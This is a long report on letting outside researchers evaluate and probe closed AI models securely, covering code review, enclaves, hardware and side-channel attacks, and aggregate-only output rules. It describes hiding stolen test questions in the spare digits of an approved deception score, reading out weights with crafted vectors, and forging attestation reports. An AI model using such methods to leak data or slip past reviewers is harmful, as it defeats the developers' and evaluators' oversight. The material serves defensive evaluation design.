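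None of this puts NDIF's models at risk of theft, since their weights are already public. But a company that used the current software to give researchers access to a closed model would not get the protection that the 2024 design offered. It would have to run researchers' code in an isolated environment with no network connection, and it would still have to decide which outputs could leave that environment.

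In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), Bau, who leads NDIF, suggests a backstop for closed models that combines contracts forbidding weight extraction with a limit on outgoing data. The limit would be so low that stealing a large model would take months or years, even using all users' combined bandwidth. At 63 kilobytes per second across all users, stealing the 1-terabyte reference model would take about six months, while sending the 40 megabytes of activations for the deception probe would take just over ten minutes.

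A limit like this is practical only because researchers can do most of their analysis on the server and download very little. Downloading the activations at every layer for a 1,000-token prompt would take about seven hours, even if nobody else were downloading anything.

### Approving code that nobody may read

Code is harder to approve when it is secret. A developer's code for running its model may reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's code may reveal how its test works. Neither wants the other to read all of its code, but each wants to be sure that the other's code won't leak its secrets.

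*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. Every program is built from smaller functions, and at some level these are too basic to be trade secrets. So the developer can show most of its code, black out the sensitive parts and prove that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this and certifies it to the other side. If none of the listed functions can send data out, the hidden code can't either, whatever order it calls them in.

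This is a good argument when an evaluator wants to protect its test questions from the developer's hidden code. Provided that only the evaluator receives the results, the developer's code can do what it likes with the questions and still have nowhere to send them. (In the 2026 pilot, Google could not rewrite all of its Gemini model's code to use open functions, and the evaluator accepted that part of it went unchecked.)

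The argument is much weaker when the evaluator's code is hidden and the developer wants to protect its model, because the evaluator does receive the results. Trask and colleagues say that the functions on this allow-list must also not leak intellectual property. Addition, multiplication and rounding each leak nothing alone, but combined they can turn a secret into a harmless-looking number, and the developer can't ban them without banning nearly all research.

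### A score with spare digits

Suppose a developer approves a script that returns a score from 0.000 to 0.999 for each statement, measuring how deceptive the model's activations look. The first decimal digit is enough to separate most of the honest statements from the deceptive ones. The script fills the other two digits with pieces of another evaluator's private test questions, taken from a file on the same server.

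The scores still work, and 0.482 looks like any other score. If the environment has already loaded the file, the script only needs to select numbers, multiply, add and round, and an allow-list that permits a probe has to permit all of those operations. The script never opens a network connection, because the developer sends out the secret as part of a result it approved.

Writing down a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes five digits. The 2,000 scores have 4,000 spare digits in total, enough for 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words of English, which could be a good part of a small test. The same digits could hold only about 1,700 of the reference model's trillion weights, so the trick is much better suited to stealing short secrets than to stealing models.

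Cutting the scores to one digit would remove the extra digits that could carry hidden data, although a dishonest script could still misuse the remaining digit. Searching the code for forbidden operations would not help, because it contains none. The reviewer has to check what each returned number depends on. A deception score should depend on the statement, its activations and the probe's coefficients, not on another evaluator's questions.

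The developer can partly test this by replacing the private file with nonsense and rerunning the script. If the scores change, the script is using the file. If they don't, the script may still be written to use the file only for a particular statement or on a particular date. The test also can't show whether the spare digits hold weights, since legitimate scores also change when the weights change.

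### Following a result back to its sources

Information-flow tracking is a stricter method. The system attaches a label, such as "private questions" or "layer 40 activations", to every sensitive value. When the script adds two numbers, the sum gets the labels of both. Before releasing a result, the system checks its labels against a rule. It would hold back the dishonest score, which would carry the label "private questions" no matter how many steps the script took to compute it from the file.

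The tracker must also follow branches that depend on the secret. For example, a script might add 0.001 to a score only if the secret's first letter comes before N. The 0.001 is a constant, so it has no label, but the score now reveals something about the letter. The tracker therefore has to label everything that changes inside such a branch. This is fairly easy in an intervention graph, where someone can trace a saved value back along the arrows, and much harder in ordinary Python.

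Error messages can leak information too. In November 2026, Liu and Yang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, 2026). Astra sent Python code to a tool that ran it and gave access to the audited model's predictions. Some of the models contained flaws that Liu and Yang had planted in a hidden layer. Before the first run, they noticed that when a call failed, the error message displayed the tool's own code, including that layer. They changed the tool to show only the caller's lines and the last line of the error. A researcher can write a script that fails on purpose, so a developer's output policy should cover error messages and printed text as well as results.

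The biggest difficulty for information-flow tracking is that every activation depends on the weights and so inherits their label. A ban on releasing anything labelled "weights" would block all research, so the developer has to make exceptions, for example for a probe's accuracy over at least 500 statements. Reviewers can then concentrate on the few lines of code that compute the permitted results, because nothing else can leave.

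An exception specifies where a result may come from but doesn't limit how much the result reveals. A script allowed to use layer 40 can still put details of that layer's activations in the spare digits of its output, so the developer also needs to limit the output's size or precision. The published accounts of PySyft and NDIF don't mention tracking of this kind.

### What review costs

In 2026, Trask and colleagues named legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, as the main bottleneck for evaluations of this kind. In the 2024 pilot, they took about half an hour to agree on one tiny computation and run it, even with everyone on the same call.

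A half-hour review is acceptable for a final experiment but too slow for exploration. Researchers often don't know which layer matters or what is wrong with their data until they have looked, and each look gives them another small change to try. Liu and Yang recorded that Astra's audits, which ran without any wait for review, took a median of 12 calls and 16 minutes each. With half an hour of review per call, a 12-call audit would take more than six hours. Reviewing all 1,219 calls in the main experiment would take about 610 hours, or 15 working weeks.

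A mock model saves some time by catching bugs before submission. NNsight can also catch bugs before the code runs, by working out the shape and type of every result without computing the numbers. But researchers can't use fabricated activations to find out which layer to look at. An open model is better for trying out an experiment, and NDIF recommends developing it on a small model before running it on a large one. Testing on an open model fails when the closed model does something the open one doesn't, which is often the reason for studying the closed model.

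The developer could also approve a template once and let the researcher vary the details. A template for activation patching might accept any pair of prompts and any of the 80 layers, so one review would cover hundreds of runs. The details that can vary must be tightly limited, because a template that accepts any vector at any point would also accept vectors such as (1, 0, 0, ...), which would let the researcher read out the weights row by row.

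Even a perfect review can't hide the model's architecture from the researcher, who needs to know the names of the model's parts to write the script. Printing a model in NNsight shows a tree of all its components. For GPT-2, the tree lists 12 blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. A mock that accurately copied a closed model's structure would reveal its number of layers, its width and perhaps its number of experts before the researcher sent any queries.

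In the 2024 pilot, the researcher could see the whole architecture, which did no harm because GPT-2 is public. Trask and colleagues consider it vital to hide parts of the architecture in realistic use and suggest building NNsight into the process. That would hide the code that runs the model, but researchers could still see the names and shapes of its parts unless the developer disguised them. For example, the developer could offer "the activation halfway through the model" instead of layer 40. That would be enough for most probes, but not for finding out what a particular attention head does.

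### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI reviewers could remove much of the delay, since a model can read a short script in seconds. No published study appears to have measured how well they catch hidden leaks in researchers' code. Liu and Yang's study comes closest, but it used a much simpler check. Their tool blocked imports, names beginning with an underscore and several other routes into its own workings. A program later searched all the calls for attempts to look inside the tool or the audited model, and Liu and Yang individually read the four it flagged. All four came from a side experiment in which Astra was allowed to see the weights, and the tool had blocked them.

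A simple filter can reduce more than a thousand calls to a handful for people to read. But Astra had no reason to cheat, and Liu and Yang call their own tool "a guard and not a security boundary". A filter that looks for suspicious names would not have flagged the spare digits.

In the study's main tests, Astra looked for flaws in medical models rather than in scripts, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. If an AI code reviewer performed similarly, it would catch most leaks but might overwhelm the developer's staff with minor warnings. A program written for the task by people who knew what kinds of flaw to look for found all 24 planted flaws.

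Developers could run the same kind of experiment on code review by planting leaks in legitimate research scripts and counting how many the AI finds. The people planting the leaks should get to try again after each rejection, because a real attacker could privately test a script against a similar AI model and revise it until it passed.

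## What does a trusted execution environment add, and whom does it protect?

Even after a script has been reviewed, whoever operates the server can run something else, and can normally read everything in the server's memory, including the weights, the researcher's test questions and the activations. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that encrypts a computation's memory and lets outsiders verify which software is running. Vendors sell it as "confidential computing". It is meant to protect the computation from the server's operator, so its value depends on who the operator is.

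### From the chip's key to the release of the weights

Trask and colleagues describe a process that starts in the factory, where Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each server processor. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip makes a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. An operator who reads the memory modules sees only scrambled data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. The two main versions for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

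Encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave sends it out, or if an administrator can log in and change that software. Outsiders therefore need to know exactly what is running. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The hashes cover the firmware, the operating system and the application. The chip signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation report.

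A hash is useful only to people who know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and so the same hash. A researcher who doesn't want to compile the code can rely on someone else who has, since one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to reveal that the software was swapped.

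The developer then makes three checks before it sends the weights. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer. The report must contain a random number the developer has just supplied, to show that the report is new. Every hash must match the expected one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave made at startup, which the developer uses to set up an encrypted connection for the weights. The researcher makes the same checks before sending the test questions.

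The processor's lowest layers of software can't be checked this way, because they are closed source and nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. The attestation report does give their version, so a developer can refuse any machine that runs an old one.

### Adding the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, so sealing off the main processor isn't enough. With the H100, NVIDIA added a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the GPU. As Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its connection to the processor. It releases the keys for that connection only after its own attestation has passed.

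The virtual machine doesn't trust the GPU by default. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about large models, the virtual machine has to obtain a signed token from the GPU confirming that the GPU is configured as expected. The developer therefore needs two reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU.

Data is unencrypted inside the GPU, both in the cores and in the GPU's own memory. On the H100 and H200, the links between GPUs also carry unencrypted data, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves for its customers.

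### Whose secrets does it keep?

If the deception probe runs on the developer's own servers, the enclave hides nothing about the model from the developer, which already has the weights. The researcher benefits more, because the developer can't read the 2,000 statements and train the model on them, provided that its own code inside the enclave can't send them out.

The researcher can also get proof of which model answered. If the attested software computes a hash of the weights and includes it in the report, the developer can't secretly substitute a better-behaved version. But the hash doesn't show whether customers get the same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes a way to check this. An enclave runs the benchmark on the model and signs the results, and users can later verify that they are talking to the model that passed. This works only if the developer also serves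 its customers from enclaves.

A trusted execution environment on the developer's own servers gives the weights some protection from thieves, but not from researchers. Anthropic names weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt the technology, since an intruder or dishonest employee who takes over the server's operating system should find only encrypted memory.

An enclave does protect the weights when the model runs on someone else's machine, such as a cloud provider's, a regulator's or the evaluator's own. The developer has to send its weights to a computer that it doesn't control, and without an enclave, the operator could copy the 1-terabyte reference model in under 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. The developer checks the attestation report before deciding whether to send the weights.

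The enclave doesn't limit what an approved result reveals in either case. The dishonest script that hides another evaluator's questions in the spare digits of its scores would run in an enclave as it does anywhere else, and the attestation report would correctly confirm that the server ran the code the developer had signed. A script that writes (1, 0, 0, ...) into a layer and returns a row of weights would also still work. The enclave's encryption doesn't cover results once they leave it, because the researcher has to be able to read them.

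An enclave can make such a leak harder to notice. On an ordinary server, the developer could watch the script run and inspect its intermediate values. If the enclave keeps the developer out to protect the researcher's questions, any check on the output must be built into the attested software before the run starts.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for a full evaluation system, treats these as separate problems. It combines an enclave, an interface that returns measurements but not raw weights, and a channel that limits how much data can leave. The proposal rates the enclave technology as ready for production. The interface, which would guard against a dishonest researcher, still has to be built and tested.

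### What it costs to read activations in an enclave

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, tested whether interpretability tools can run in an enclave at all. It used Tinfoil's platform to run GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. It read the activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the test. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, so they have an interest in a good result.

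With vllm-lens attached, the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time. For ordinary inference, meaning just producing text, the usual figure is 5% to 7%. GLM-5.1's own figures were 33.4% and 6.7%. The higher figure seems to come from a second model, for which McCann-Sayles and Verma give the timings:

| Setup | Enclave off | Enclave on | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
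| Recording switched off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recording switched off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Most of the gap comes from turning off the "recording". A GPU runs instructions sent by the main processor, and one token takes hundreds of them. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens uses hooks, small pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and replaying a recording doesn't run any Python. The tool therefore has to turn the recording off and send every instruction separately, which programmers call eager mode.

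In an enclave, each of those instructions has to cross the encrypted connection. The GPU can't access the processor's protected memory, so everything passes through a staging area called a bounce buffer. Verma and Drean found that with the enclave on, starting a single GPU operation took 2 to 2.5 times as long on the H200 and 3.5 to 4 times as long on Blackwell's B300. The calculations inside the GPU took almost no extra time.

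The table also shows a larger slowdown than the headline figure. Switching off the recording made the model about 3.5 times slower even without the enclave. A developer that offers hooks like these on ordinary servers already has this slowdown, so an extra third from the enclave is unlikely to decide whether it offers access. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers with hooks, which for the deception probe would be one layer out of 80.

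The enclave should also slow the probe less than it slows text generation. A model reads a whole statement in one pass, and many statements can share that pass, so the fixed overhead of each instruction is spread over more work. Verma and Drean saw this effect when they ran a large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s. The enclave increased the delay between tokens by 118% when the model handled one short request at a time, but by 49% when it handled 32 long ones.

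Nobody seems to have published timings for computing gradients on activations in an enclave. The closest comparison is training, which also sends a signal backwards through the model. Verma and Drean found that training ran 18% to 32% slower in an enclave.

Other measurements support the low figure for ordinary inference. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs (2024)* found less than 7% overhead for most typical queries on the H100's generation of GPUs, and Khan and colleagues found a low single-digit percentage loss on a well-configured Blackwell system. Verma and Drean measured much higher overhead, mainly because the software wasn't adapted to enclaves. With adapted software, they reduced the overhead to about 1%.

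### Attacks with a soldering iron

An enclave's memory sits on modules that plug into the server, and someone who can open the case can put a device between the modules and the processor. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham did this with a board that cost less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, redirects memory addresses. According to Intel (2025), it let them freely read and write memory that SGX, an older Intel enclave, was supposed to protect.

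The TEE.fail attack, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *Poster: TEE.fail*, is more worrying for a developer that wants to send out its weights. Server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that monitors memory traffic. By matching repeated patterns, they recovered a secret Intel signing key while the chip was using it. Intel's own system still rated the machine as fully trusted.

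With that key, they could sign an attestation report for any computer. They also presented another machine's NVIDIA report as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU work with no protection.

A thief therefore doesn't need to get near the server that holds the weights. They can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to produce a valid report. A developer that accepts any valid report would then send the weights to an unprotected machine.

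The attacks have kept improving. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) built a small board that can be installed in minutes and doesn't slow the memory down. It drops the server's writes to memory, so the enclave keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. They used it on Intel TDX to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The board can also interfere with AMD's enclaves.

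Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop attackers with physical access. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for Battering RAM or the related WireTap attack. It noted that some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against Battering RAM, and advised customers to check who controls the machine. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw, SecurityWeek reported. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't update the memory encryption in current chips.

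The manufacturers' position is reasonable, since Intel's documents excluded such attackers from the threat model as early as 2021. But many customers buy enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers.

An evaluation is therefore better run in a guarded data centre that belongs to neither the developer nor the evaluator. Otherwise, the developer's staff would have physical access to a machine holding the researcher's questions, or the evaluator's staff to one holding the model's weights. The developer should also accept attestation reports only from specific chips that it knows to be in that data centre. Chuang and colleagues say that some blockchain projects are already introducing checks of this kind. In the Gemini pilot, by contrast, Google made the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report.

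The risk of physical tampering depends on what there is to steal. A large AI company seems very unlikely to solder devices onto its own servers to steal a few thousand test questions, because the scandal would hurt it far more than a bad score would. The weights of a leading model would give an attacker a much stronger motive.

### Attacks through software

Physical attacks require someone to touch a server, but the attack in *Mior (2026)* needs only control of the host's software, which any cloud operator has and a hacker might get. It targets AMD's security processor, a small chip that sets up the enclave's protections at startup. The attack reroutes that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the startup checks pass even though the protections are not in place. The attacker can then read or change the enclave's memory, or forge its reports.

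Side channels are clues that a computation leaves behind, such as its timing or traces in shared parts of the chip. *SKYFALL* uses traces left in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, to recover information from a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News covered SKYFALL and the Mior attack in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Side channels can also expose model weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by watching how encrypted memory changed.

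When a manufacturer can fix a software flaw, the developer can protect itself by refusing to send its weights to machines with older firmware. But this works only once the flaw is public, and the developer can't get back weights it sent before then.

Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can also divert a connection to the enclave after the attestation check. The client checks a genuine server but then encrypts its data for a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The startup key that Trask and colleagues put in the report is also meant to tie the two together, so a developer should test it against this attack before trusting it to protect model weights.

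Published designs for AI evaluation mostly don't address these problems. *PAL\*M*, for example, treats defences against side channels as outside its scope. This is reasonable for a research prototype, but a developer deciding whether to send its weights has to consider side channels. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not enough on its own to secure a whole system.

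### Trusting the manufacturer, and running larger models

Even a flawless enclave would replace trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker. If Intel mishandled its certification keys or colluded with the operator, the reports would be worthless. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the guarantees only to users who believe that the two are unlikely to collude. An American developer using American chips can probably believe that, but a government worried about American intelligence agencies might not.

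Model size is a more practical problem. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so the reference model would barely fit. Larger models need several servers, with encryption and attestation across all of them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

Splitting a model across GPUs also increases the slowdown from running it in an enclave, because the GPUs have to exchange partial results for every token and each exchange adds a fixed delay. Verma and Drean found that with a single request, Kimi K2.6 in an enclave kept 59% of its normal speed when split across four B300 GPUs and 46% when split across eight. With 128 requests at once, the figures were 73% and 68%.

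### A record that regulators can check

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses an enclave to show regulators what an AI agent did without showing them its weights. The agent is a model that acts through tools such as email. Before the agent starts, a planning model lists the steps the task should need. A monitor in the enclave compares all actions with the list, blocks any that aren't on it, and records each decision in a log. Each log entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can delete or reorder entries unnoticed. The hardware signs the whole log.

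Producing this evidence added less than 1% to the running time. Several regulators can each check it without trusting one another or the developer. The hardware report covers only the software present at launch, so it doesn't directly prove that the system then installed the restrictions for each task.

A similar log could prove which script a researcher ran and on which weights. It would be less useful for detecting a leak, because KNOX's monitor flags actions that aren't on a list of allowed ones, and returning a score would be allowed.

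### Could mathematics replace the hardware?

Two cryptographic methods could provide some of the same protections without requiring anyone to trust a chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights and then proves that a given answer came from those weights, without revealing them. This would show the researcher which model answered but wouldn't hide the questions from the developer. Secure multi-party computation could hide both the weights and the questions, because it splits every number into random-looking pieces and several computers calculate with the pieces without seeing the whole. Both methods are slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, so proving the probe's 2,000 runs could take three weeks, even on a model that small. PUMA, a multi-party system from 2023, needed about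 five minutes to produce a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would have to improve enormously to compete with an enclave that adds a third to the running time. Both methods would also let the same spare digits through.

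## Which interpretability analyses survive if only summary statistics come back?

An aggregate-only rule is meant to limit how much an approved result reveals, which code review and enclaves don't do. Researchers can take out summary statistics over many inputs, such as a probe's accuracy, but nothing about any single input. Hospitals and statistics offices have used similar rules for years so that researchers can analyse patient and tax records they aren't allowed to copy.

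### How data centres check results

A secure data centre lets researchers analyse confidential records on its own computers, and staff check each table or graph before releasing it. Under OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy*, which covers English patient records, two trained checkers independently review every result.

Checkers look for small groups, because an average over two people lets either of them work out the other's value. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) explains that three people is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, but most organisations now require 5 or 10 to leave a margin for error. UK LLC, a British collection of health studies, blocks any count below 10, including zero, under its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rules. A zero can be revealing because, for example, a count showing that nobody in a village earns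 more than £45,000 gives a reader information about every resident.

A summary of a large group can still expose one member whose value is far larger than the rest, such as a top footballer living in a small village. Ritchie gives a list of 20 amounts in which the largest is £2,301, the second £624 and most of the others £4. The list passes one common test because the 18 smallest amounts add up to more than 10% of the largest. It fails another, which requires the two largest to make up less than 90% of the total, because they make up slightly more. Slides published by KonsortSWD, a German consortium for social data, give a simpler rule of thumb, that the largest contributor must account for less than half of the total.

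Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), which govern health data in Northern Ireland, require a statistical model to have at least 10 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. A model with fewer may simply reproduce the data it was fitted to. The deception probe has 10,000 coefficients and only 2,000 statements, so its coefficients would fail this test by a wide margin.

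### Averaging protects patients better than weights

These rules protect individual records. The more patients an average includes, the less it reveals about any one of them. But a closed model's main secret is its weights, and the same weights process every input, so averaging over more inputs doesn't hide them.

In the reference model, if the server averages 500 activation vectors entry by entry, it reduces 10 MB of activations to 20 kB. The result still contains 10,000 numbers, as many as a single raw vector, because averaging over inputs keeps the model's full width.

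In the toy model from earlier, a final activation vector of (a, b) produces logits (a, b, 2a + b). Activations (1, 3) and (3, 1) therefore produce logits (1, 3, 5) and (3, 1, 7). The average activation is (2, 2) and the average logits are (2, 2, 6), which fit the same formula. Someone who collects 10,000 sufficiently different pairs of averages from the reference model can therefore solve for the matrix *W*, just as they could with raw vectors. Averaging does disrupt this attack in nonlinear parts of the model, but a developer can't rely on that everywhere.

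Prompts also differ from patients because researchers can write their own. A researcher could submit 100 copies of one prompt, each with a different number of spaces at the end, and the average would be close to the raw value for that prompt.

Finally, Ritchie's guide assumes that researchers are honest. Output checking "does not consider 'bad hat' actors", partly because checkers probably couldn't detect deliberate falsification and partly because vetting should keep such people out. The Honest Broker Service looks for hidden spreadsheet tabs and text that matches the background colour, and it punishes researchers who try to smuggle data out this way. But a secret encoded in the third decimal place of a deception score would look like an ordinary result. A developer worried about a state-backed researcher therefore needs limits that work even if checkers miss the hidden data.

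### An aggregate-only rule for a model

Write aᵢ for everything the model computes on input i, including its output. Under an aggregate-only rule, a result can leave only if it has the form

y = round(F(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)),

where y is a list of k numbers. The developer has to decide which functions F to allow, how large n must be, how coarsely to round, and how large k may be. For the reference model, reasonable starting values might be:

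- **Functions:** accuracies, rates, average changes in an output score, and similarity scores. The developer writes these functions, and the researcher chooses the prompts, labels and layers. The list excludes averages of single entries of an activation vector, since a researcher could request all 10,000 one by one.
- **Inputs:** at least 100 that really differ, with no single input contributing more than half of the result.
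- **Precision:** three digits, or about 10 bits per number.
- **Dimensions:** at most 4,000 numbers per result.

The largest permitted result is then 40,000 bits, or 5 kB. Even if a dishonest researcher used every digit to encode weights, copying the whole model would take 200 million such results. But 5 kB could hold more than 2,000 tokens of another evaluator's test questions, so the size limit does little to protect short secrets. Their protection depends on the developer writing the functions, because a researcher who could write F might make it return the same secret for every input, and the average would then reveal it.

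Rounding also helps against people who combine results. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* added rounding to its older ban on small counts because readers can learn about individuals by combining releases. Rounding makes it harder to isolate one input's contribution by subtracting two averages that differ only by that input, though it doesn't stop a patient attacker with many queries. Developers can also add noise to the averages.

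### What each analysis needs

| Analysis | What has to come back | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 1 number | Survives |
| Ablation of whole layers | 80 numbers | Survives |
| Similarity between layers | 3,160 numbers for all pairs | Survives |
| Activation patching | 4,000 numbers | Survives with a loss |
| Mean difference between two prompt sets | 1 number for its size, 10,000 for the vector | Survives with a loss |
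| Steering effect | A few rates | Survives with a loss |
| Feature browsing | The texts that activate each feature most | Does not survive |
| Circuit tracing | A graph for each prompt | Does not survive |
| Hunting for unexpected behaviour | Whatever turns out to look odd | Does not survive |

**Probe accuracy** survives easily, as long as the server fits the probe. Accuracy on 2,000 statements can take only 2,001 values, so it reveals at most 11 bits. The researcher can also request the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the text, to check whether the activations improve on it.

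*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports results from lie detectors trained for four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used only text scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A detector with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than a text-only detector with 3,000 transcripts. For this task, a developer could let the detector read one hidden layer and keep the rest closed with almost no drop in its score.

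**Ablation** means switching off part of a model, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measuring what changes. The researcher doesn't need to know the original values. Ablating each layer of an 80-layer model in turn gives 80 numbers, such as the drop in accuracy on a test.

Ablation can also correct a misleading probe result. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that the probes relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed. The activations contained a little information about whether the answer was right, but that information mostly didn't affect the answers. Both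 findings are summary statistics that would pass the rule.

**Similarity between layers** has a standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put one layer's activations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each entry, and another layer's in Y. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Each pair of layers gives one number, however wide the layers are.

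The score needs a baseline, though. Usama and Chang found that models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score may mostly reflect architecture. The score can also depend on how the researcher groups the inputs. Models resembled each other more on 201 hard problems than on 224 easy ones, but in mathematics the pattern was reversed. The hard and easy groups both meet the rule's minimum of 100 problems. Splitting them by subject would leave some groups below that minimum, so a researcher would need more problems to compare all four subjects. The rule would also block the score for the five problems that every model solved, but little would be lost, since Usama and Chang themselves treat that score with caution.

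### Activation patching in numbers

Suppose a researcher has two 50-token prompts, one about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum, and wants to know where the reference model handles each landmark's location. The raw activations for both prompts are 2 × 50 × 80 vectors of 20 kB each, or 160 MB. Patching instead overwrites one vector at a time and measures how much the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" changes. With 80 layers and 50 positions, this gives 4,000 effects. At 2 bytes each, they take up 8 kB, 20,000 times less than the activations.

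The 4,000 effects still come from a single pair of prompts. To comply with the rule, the researcher has to average over at least 100 pairs. The result stays the same size, but the server has to do at least 400,000 patched runs instead of 4,000. The researcher also has to align the prompts. Landmark names differ in their number of tokens, so the average has to be taken over roles, such as "last token of the landmark", rather than over a fixed position such as position 7.

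More seriously, an average can mix different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits, the sets of internal connections that a model uses for a task. One task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a bag to". In all three models tested, the circuit for names didn't work well when single letters replaced the names, and the circuit for letters didn't work well on names. An average over both kinds of prompt could therefore show a mechanism that the model uses for neither. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a separate average for each kind of prompt, if they know how to divide the prompts.

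**The mean difference between two prompt sets** loses more. Researchers often subtract the average activation on honest replies from the average on deceptive ones and treat the resulting vector as a direction for deception. The server can return the vector's length, which is one number, but not the vector itself, which has 10,000. Researchers can still use the vector if the server stores it under a name, but they can compare it with vectors from other projects only if the server has a function for that.

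**Steering** works the same way. The server adds the stored vector to the activations on, say, 500 prompts and reports that refusals fell from 80% to 20%. This may mean that the vector controls refusal or that the model started writing nonsense, and reading a few replies would show which. Replies reveal very little about the weights, at most 17 bits per token, so a developer worried only about theft could release some. But it may still withhold them because a model that has stopped refusing could give dangerous answers.

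### Features, circuits and surprises

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, usually learned by a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It splits each activation into features, many of which people can interpret, such as "legal language" or "the user is upset". To find out what a feature represents, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most. These texts correspond to maximum values, which Ritchie classes as unsafe. The KonsortSWD slides also contain a simple rule of thumb against releasing maximum values.

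That caution makes sense for patients but is excessive here. If the researcher supplied a million public texts, the server only has to return the index numbers of the 20 that activate each feature most, at about 20 bits each. That is 400 bits per feature, or 50 megabytes for a dictionary with a million features. A developer that wants to allow feature browsing could make an exception for rankings of texts the researcher supplied, but not for texts from its own training data, because returning those would leak the data. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) recommends that an interface also report how much of the activation the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which can be returned as an average. The paper warns that a feature being active doesn't show that it caused anything, so researchers would still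 need ablation or steering to check.

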